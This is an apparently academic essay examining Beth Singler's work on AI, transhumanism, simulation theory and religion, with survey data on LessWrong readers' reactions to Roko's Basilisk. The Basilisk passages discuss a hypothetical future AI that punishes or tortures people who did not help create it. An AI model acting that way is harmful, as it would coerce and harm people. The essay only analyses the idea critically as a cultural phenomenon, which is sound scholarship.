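Speakers at the conference expressed hope for the future. One, whom Singler calls E, said that humanity had a duty to phase out suffering and could use technology to make people happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society kept docile with drugs. E answered that happier people would be more active and more inclined to explore. Speakers talked about a posthuman future among the stars and treated the Earth as disposable. Singler compares this to the early Christian hope for purified bodies in a perfect new world. When she suggested a religious parallel at the conference, the participants strongly denied it.

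Singler's main example of despair is the reaction to the Basilisk. She explains it by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of dirt as "matter out of place". She proposes that people become anxious when they perceive "mind out of place", and the Basilisk is an extreme case because it seems to act on us before it exists. Roko would have said that only our own prediction affects us in the present, but a prediction of being watched and judged can frighten someone much as a watcher would.

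Singler argues that hope and despair both grow out of anxiety about the present and lead to calls for action. The same event could prompt either. During the conference, the program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at Go. One speaker was delighted, having won a bet on when it would happen, while a Twitter user wrote, "NOW I'm scared." Noreen Herzfeld (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the companion that Singler co-edited, finds a similar mix of hope and fear in attitudes to AI in general. Herzfeld thinks AI can be viewed as a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future.

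The evidence for hope is stronger than the evidence for despair. Singler attended the conference herself, though it was a single event. For LessWrong, she relies heavily on Yudkowsky's statement about other people's distress. She also quotes a Twitter user who would refuse to have children if an AI were going to torture them, and takes this as a sign that the Basilisk affects life decisions. But the user was answering a hypothetical question and may never have changed any plans because of it.

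### Whether anyone believed it

LessWrong members have objected that commenters immediately rejected Roko's argument and that journalists mistook Yudkowsky's reaction for everyone's. The best figures come from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which covers readers of LessWrong and related blogs. Of the 1,469 people who answered the question, 72% said the argument was incorrect, 5% said it was correct, and 23% accepted it in some sense but thought its conclusions did not apply. The 5% may be too high, because some of those respondents admitted they did not know what the Basilisk was.

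Of 1,518 respondents, 714 said they had never worried about it. Of the 804 who had, 711 (88%) had never worried for longer than an hour. Thirteen people reported worrying for a month or more.

The survey also offers some evidence about the accusation, reported by Singler, that the Basilisk was a device for raising money. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. Their gifts came to $6,601, about 5% of the total, which was roughly in proportion to their numbers. People who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to worry about such things and to donate, which could explain the pattern even if the threat prompted no donations.

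Volunteers gave these answers six years after the post, and the people it upset most may have left by then, so the survey cannot show how the original readers felt. Even so, the answers make it very unlikely that the community as a whole lived in fear of the Basilisk. Singler's narrower claim that some people were distressed is consistent with both the survey and Yudkowsky's comment.

Singler's comparison with Pascal would hold even if nobody had believed Roko, because it concerns the form of the argument. Her point about boundaries depends only on how people react, including those who reject the Basilisk. One survey respondent dismissed it as silly and mildly off-putting, and complained that it set a "Rational Devil" beside the AI's "Rational Messiah". Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had far more regular readers among the respondents than LessWrong did, provides an example that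 Singler does not cite. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), he combined simulation and acausal bargaining in a speculation about God, and published it on April Fools' Day so that he could say he was only joking. But not every rejection marks a boundary. Someone who says that the AI would gain nothing from torture has found a flaw in the argument, and could raise the same objection with a theologian.

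Bailey's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires an intensive concern with extensive effects. A worry that passes within an hour does not qualify, so for nearly all the respondents the Basilisk was not implicit religion in his sense. Singler's 2019 article also describes a pledge made by members of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with LessWrong, to give at least a tenth of their income, for life or until they retire, to whatever will do the most good. Singler calls this "a form of secular tithing". The pledge fits Bailey's definition better because the people who take it have reorganised part of their lives around a commitment, though most of them have probably never worried much about Roko's AI.

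## Whether "religion" is the right word

Most people who discuss simulation theory would call it science or philosophy, and many of the transhumanists Singler has met dislike the word "religion." Whether they are right depends partly on what the word means.

### The duck test

Singler told Mason that nobody has come up with a sufficient definition of religion. But if something looks like a duck and quacks like a duck, she said, "people will say it's a duck."

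Put that way, the test only predicts what people will call things, which is easy to accept. Later in the interview, after talking about simulation theory and the telos of the universe, she used it to make her own judgment: "It's quacking like a duck to me." That judgment is easier to dispute, because someone has to decide which features count as quacking and how many are enough.

Whether something resembles a religion also depends on which religion it is compared with. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview about AI and religion, Singler said that "religion" in this context is often shorthand for a mainly Western European, Protestant kind of Christianity, with a simplified all-knowing, all-powerful God. People who have that model in mind will notice resemblances to Christianity and may miss others. The model fits simulation theory poorly, because the theory's layers of creators have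 more in common with Gnosticism than with the creator in Genesis.

### Content, function and narrative

Some scholars define religion by its content, usually a belief in gods or the supernatural. A writer in The New Atlantis describes biblical religion as the belief that a God created the world, is active in it, and expects people to behave in certain ways. The writer concludes that transhumanism does not qualify, since most transhumanists have no God and think such expectations come only from us. Simulation theory fits this description better. The simulators would by definition have made our world, they could intervene in it, and Bostrom thought we would have to consider that they might reward or punish us. The theory fails to qualify mainly if gods must be supernatural, because simulators would be subject to the laws of their own universe.

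Others define religion by its function, such as giving people something that matters most to them or holding a community together. Singler attributes a definition of this sort to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that new religions now come more from Silicon Valley than from churches, according to The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026). She told Mason that this is not always her favourite definition, but that transhumanists who dedicate their lives to bringing about a particular future would meet it.

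Singler herself mostly studies narratives and their images and stock plot elements. Narrative form is the easiest standard to meet, because someone can tell a story in religious form without believing in any god or changing how she lives. It also supports the weakest conclusion, because even if simulation theory has the form of a creation story, the people who repeat it may not be religious.

The three approaches give different answers in some hard cases:

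| | Content | Function | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A philosopher who thinks the simulation hypothesis is 20% likely | No, since she thinks it is probably false | No | Only in the hypothesis she is considering |
| An entrepreneur who repeats it as near certain | Yes, if natural makers count as gods | Only if it changes how he lives | Yes, especially if he says what the simulators want |
| A group that prays to the simulators | Yes, if natural makers count as gods | Probably, if members pray together regularly | Yes |

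A philosopher can be even more detached than the one in the table. *Are you praying to a videogame God?* treats the hypothesis purely as a thought experiment, which needs only to be logically possible, and gives reasons to doubt it, such as the lack of an adequate account of consciousness. A functional definition of religion could still be too broad if devotion to a subject were enough, because a great many academics would then count as religious.

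The entrepreneur resembles Musk in 2016. Saying on a stage that we are probably simulated requires very little commitment. Musk's later advice not to be boring would matter more under a functional definition of religion, if he or anyone else organised their life around it.

The third case is hypothetical, because Singler documents no group that prays to simulators. The nearest examples in her work are the tweet about thanking the simulation and Prisco's Turing Church, which includes a simulator among its models of God. The tweet opens with "remember kids" and is probably a joke. But Singler thinks jokes can matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (Singler and Cotter 2020), she explained that some people wrote "Jedi" on the census in 2001 and 2011 because they resented being asked about their religion, yet the more people talked about Jediism, the more legitimate it seemed. A joke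 about simulators could develop in the same way, but one tweet isn't evidence that it has.

Some groups interested in AI call themselves churches, and others prefer "un-religion". Singler told Cotter that a sceptic could say these are not really religions, but asked, "who gets to decide that?" Many believers would say that they do. One example in Farsight's interview is Anthony Levandowski, the engineer behind a church called Way of the Future, who argued that an AI able to do everything a god can do would in effect be a god. Singler called this a kind of Turing test for divinity and said that a religious believer would find it ridiculous, since nobody can create a god. That objection is weaker against simulators, who would have existed before us.

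### Evidence and faith

Enthusiasts usually reject the word because they take religion to mean belief without evidence. Singler's essay *fAIth*, published in the magazine Aeon in 2017, describes people who are "aggressively secular" but use "eerily religious" language. The extract in RealClearReligion's *The Language of Transhumanists Is Eerily Religious. Why?* mentions AI "oracles", technology "evangelists" and the media's habit of calling Kurzweil a prophet. Another passage, which circulates under the title *Why is the language of transhumanists and religion so similar?*, draws larger parallels. It compares the singularity to a god-like being or a moment of rapture, uploading our minds to an escape from the flesh, and an eternal computer simulation of suffering to hell. Simulation appears in this list only as a place of punishment, not as the idea that our own world is simulated.

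The larger parallels are better evidence than the vocabulary. Journalists chose the word "prophet", although Singler told Mason that Kurzweil has played up to it. Some people in the industry use "evangelist" as their job title, probably without thinking of its religious meaning.

The essay also helps explain why the comparison offends people. Singler cites the historian Keith Thomas on an older, cyclical view of history, in which an inventor was someone who found what had been lost. From the sixteenth century, Europeans increasingly saw knowledge as cumulative. She argues that people who think this way see religion as a leftover that something newer should replace. Telling them that their newest idea resembles religion is therefore much like calling it backward.

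Singler told Mason that people in these circles often reply that they have evidence, even mathematical proof. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that computer processing power doubles about every two years. They extend the trend to human-level intelligence and then to the singularity. According to an essay excerpted by the Oxford Martin School, many transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, with a philosophy grounded in reason and empiricism. Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, concedes that transhumanists and believers want some of the same things, including infinite being and infinite bliss. But he says transhumanists intend to get them through science and technology, while religious beliefs are often superstitious.

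Singler disagrees with the contrast because "there are different forms of evidence for different things." She did not say which forms she meant, and she took no position on the enthusiasts' claims. Believers do appeal to evidence, including testimony, personal experience and historical documents, so "belief without evidence" is a poor definition of religion. But her reply does not show that the two sides' evidence is equally good. According to the Oxford Martin School's excerpt, chips went from 3,500 transistors to more than a billion in thirty years. That is about 18 doublings, or one every 20 months, and anyone can check whether the trend continues. Few religious claims can be checked this way. The enthusiasts must also assume that enough processing power leads to intelligence, but researchers can test that too.

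Simulation theorists are in a weaker position than people who forecast advances in computing. Bostrom's formula is mathematically sound, but nobody has observed a posthuman civilisation, so nobody can measure the quantities that go into it. Messerly's defence does not help simulation theorists, because they are describing the world as it supposedly already is and have no project to carry out. Someone who is certain that we are simulated has gone beyond the evidence, but that alone does not make them religious, since investors and football supporters often do the same.

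### "Religion" as an insult

Singler knows that some of the groups she studies would consider it harmful to be called religious, because to them it means being called irrational. In her 2026 interview with Brickell, she said that people should not treat "religion" as a dirty word or be afraid to use it about their own cultures. She thinks people who dismiss religion miss a chance to notice the collective, bodily and material sides of their own discussions about AI, and lose whatever is useful in thousands of years of religious thought about the same questions. She attributed part of the discomfort to a fear of doing the "things" of religion, such as praying or using icons. If she is right, simulation theory may be respectable in secular company partly because people can discuss who made the world without having to pray.

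The word "religion" has long been used as an insult in discussions of AI. Singler and Watts give several examples in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their Cambridge companion. In 1969 the philosopher Peter Geach, approaching machine intelligence from a theological perspective, called belief in it "idolatry". In 1972 Guy Robinson wondered in the journal *Mind* whether Geach meant this to explain the belief or was merely "name calling". In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Other technologists mocked him, and the mockery seemed to grow when they learned about his religious beliefs, which gave them an easy way to explain his claim without examining it.

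In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Moynihan finds the same habit in current disputes. Commentators describe the split between people who want to speed up AI and those who want to slow it down as a "religious schism". Critics also accuse climate scientists and "woke" activists of following secular religions. Moynihan notes that the phrase is often simply an insult that implies irrational zeal.

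The comparison to religion is hostile in IAI's *The false religion of transhumanism*, which accuses transhumanists of wanting to "copy life, edit humanity, and delete death". Singler avoids words like "false". When an audience member at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in Britain, asked whether AI would lead to "fake religions", she questioned the word "fake", as she recounts in Singler and Eiviler (2025), *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*. Dismissing simulation theory in IAI's manner would require assuming that whatever resembles religion is false, or at least unreasonable to believe. Singler assumes neither. A theist would reject the assumption, and an atheist would still need a separate argument against the simulators, since disproving the God of Genesis would not disprove them.

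### What a resemblance can show

A resemblance to religion does not show whether simulation theory is true. Singler would agree, since she practises what she calls methodological agnosticism, but some writers have tried to discredit ideas with such comparisons. Moynihan describes how the philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was Christian eschatology (the doctrine of the last things) in secular form. Moynihan calls this "genealogical undermining", which means using an idea's origins to attack its rational credentials.

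Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress was not taken from eschatology. The apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see themselves as makers of their own history. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to every question, including what history was for, and they stretched the idea of progress to provide an answer it could not give. Blumenberg blamed Christianity for creating that expectation and did not think the overreach made progress itself illegitimate.

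Moynihan applies this to AI. He argues that religious themes in discussions of AI risk are a reason to watch for distortion, but that the risks may still be real. He finds the distortion in the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would bring history to a perfect, final state.

He does not discuss simulation theory, but his approach applies well to it. Bostrom's argument gives us a reason to take the possibility of simulators seriously, but not to think that they have a plan for us or that our lives are a test. People who add such claims may be answering a question they inherited from religion, and the claims need separate support.

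Another criticism is that "religion" can cover any sufficiently large idea. Singler partly concedes this. She told Mason that it is hard to have big ideas without using language similar to that of earlier ones. Some parallels may therefore show only that English speakers share a vocabulary. Functional definitions are especially vulnerable to this criticism, because people can devote their lives to nearly anything.

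Singler's narrative approach can exclude some large ideas from religion if she says which features she is looking for. Big Bang cosmology, for example, describes the early history of the entire universe but includes no maker or purpose, while the simulation hypothesis does include a maker.

A harder problem is that Singler picks out religious language without comparing it with the other language people use. Simulation theorists take much of their vocabulary from video games, including "glitch", "avatar" and "NPC", and these gaming terms might well outnumber religious ones. She admitted to Cotter that some of her cases are "very, very small moments" and that scientists have complained about her sample sizes. Small cases can establish that a religious pattern exists, but not that it is the main one.

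Lemasters (2024), in a favourable review titled *Beth Singler, Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that philosophers of religion may find too little in Singler's book about what exists and what people should do. He thinks it would be unfair to expect more from an introduction.

### NPC talk, fatalism and distraction

Singler's agnosticism covers whether these stories are true. She does have views about their effects.

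Singler thinks calling other people NPCs affects how we treat them, and she tentatively linked the habit to simulation theory. She told Mason that "philosophical zombies", imagined beings that behave exactly like people but have no consciousness, are also moving from academic into public discussion.

Singler offered no data for the link. Her example of people being treated like machines is Amazon workers who protested that they were not robots, and their complaint was about breaks and respect. The insult could also have come directly from gaming. Simulation theory doesn't generally justify the insult either. Bostrom's simulated people are conscious, and if all of us are simulated, nobody has grounds to look down on anyone else. Contempt makes sense only in a version where a few people are conscious and the rest are not. Researchers could test her suggestion by asking whether people who believe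 the simulation hypothesis are more likely to doubt that strangers have inner lives.

Her worry about fatalism concerns the singularity. Algorithms already make small decisions about people's lives, she told Mason, and people who hear that machines will one day make all the decisions may accept this as a natural progression. She added that some of those who describe this future as inevitable want others to believe in it. Her worry is plausible, but she cited no study of whether such talk makes anyone more passive. Simulation theory gives less cause for concern, since it includes no forecast about who will control our lives, and Bostrom recommends living much as before.

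Singler explains that a biblical prophecy was a comment on the present, warning of what would happen if people did not change their ways. She suggests interpreting technological forecasts in the same way. When Kurzweil says that we will become more intelligent, and even sexier, he is telling us what he thinks is wrong with people now. Such a warning makes sense only if the future can still change, so in this case the religious reading discourages fatalism.

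Her best-documented concern is that people who imagine AI making god-like choices in the future may overlook the choices that algorithms make today. In 2020 an algorithm used schools' past results to help set British students' A-level grades, the school-leaving grades that universities use for admission. Many students received lower grades than predicted. When they objected, the public explanation was that a "mutant algorithm" had gone wrong. Singler pointed out that the algorithm had done what people designed it to do, with the data and weights they gave it.

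The case shows clearly how talk of a machine with a will of its own can shift blame away from the people who built it. It is weaker evidence of distraction, because the students noticed the harm at once and protested. The word "mutant" also comes from science fiction, and simulation theory had nothing to do with the affair.
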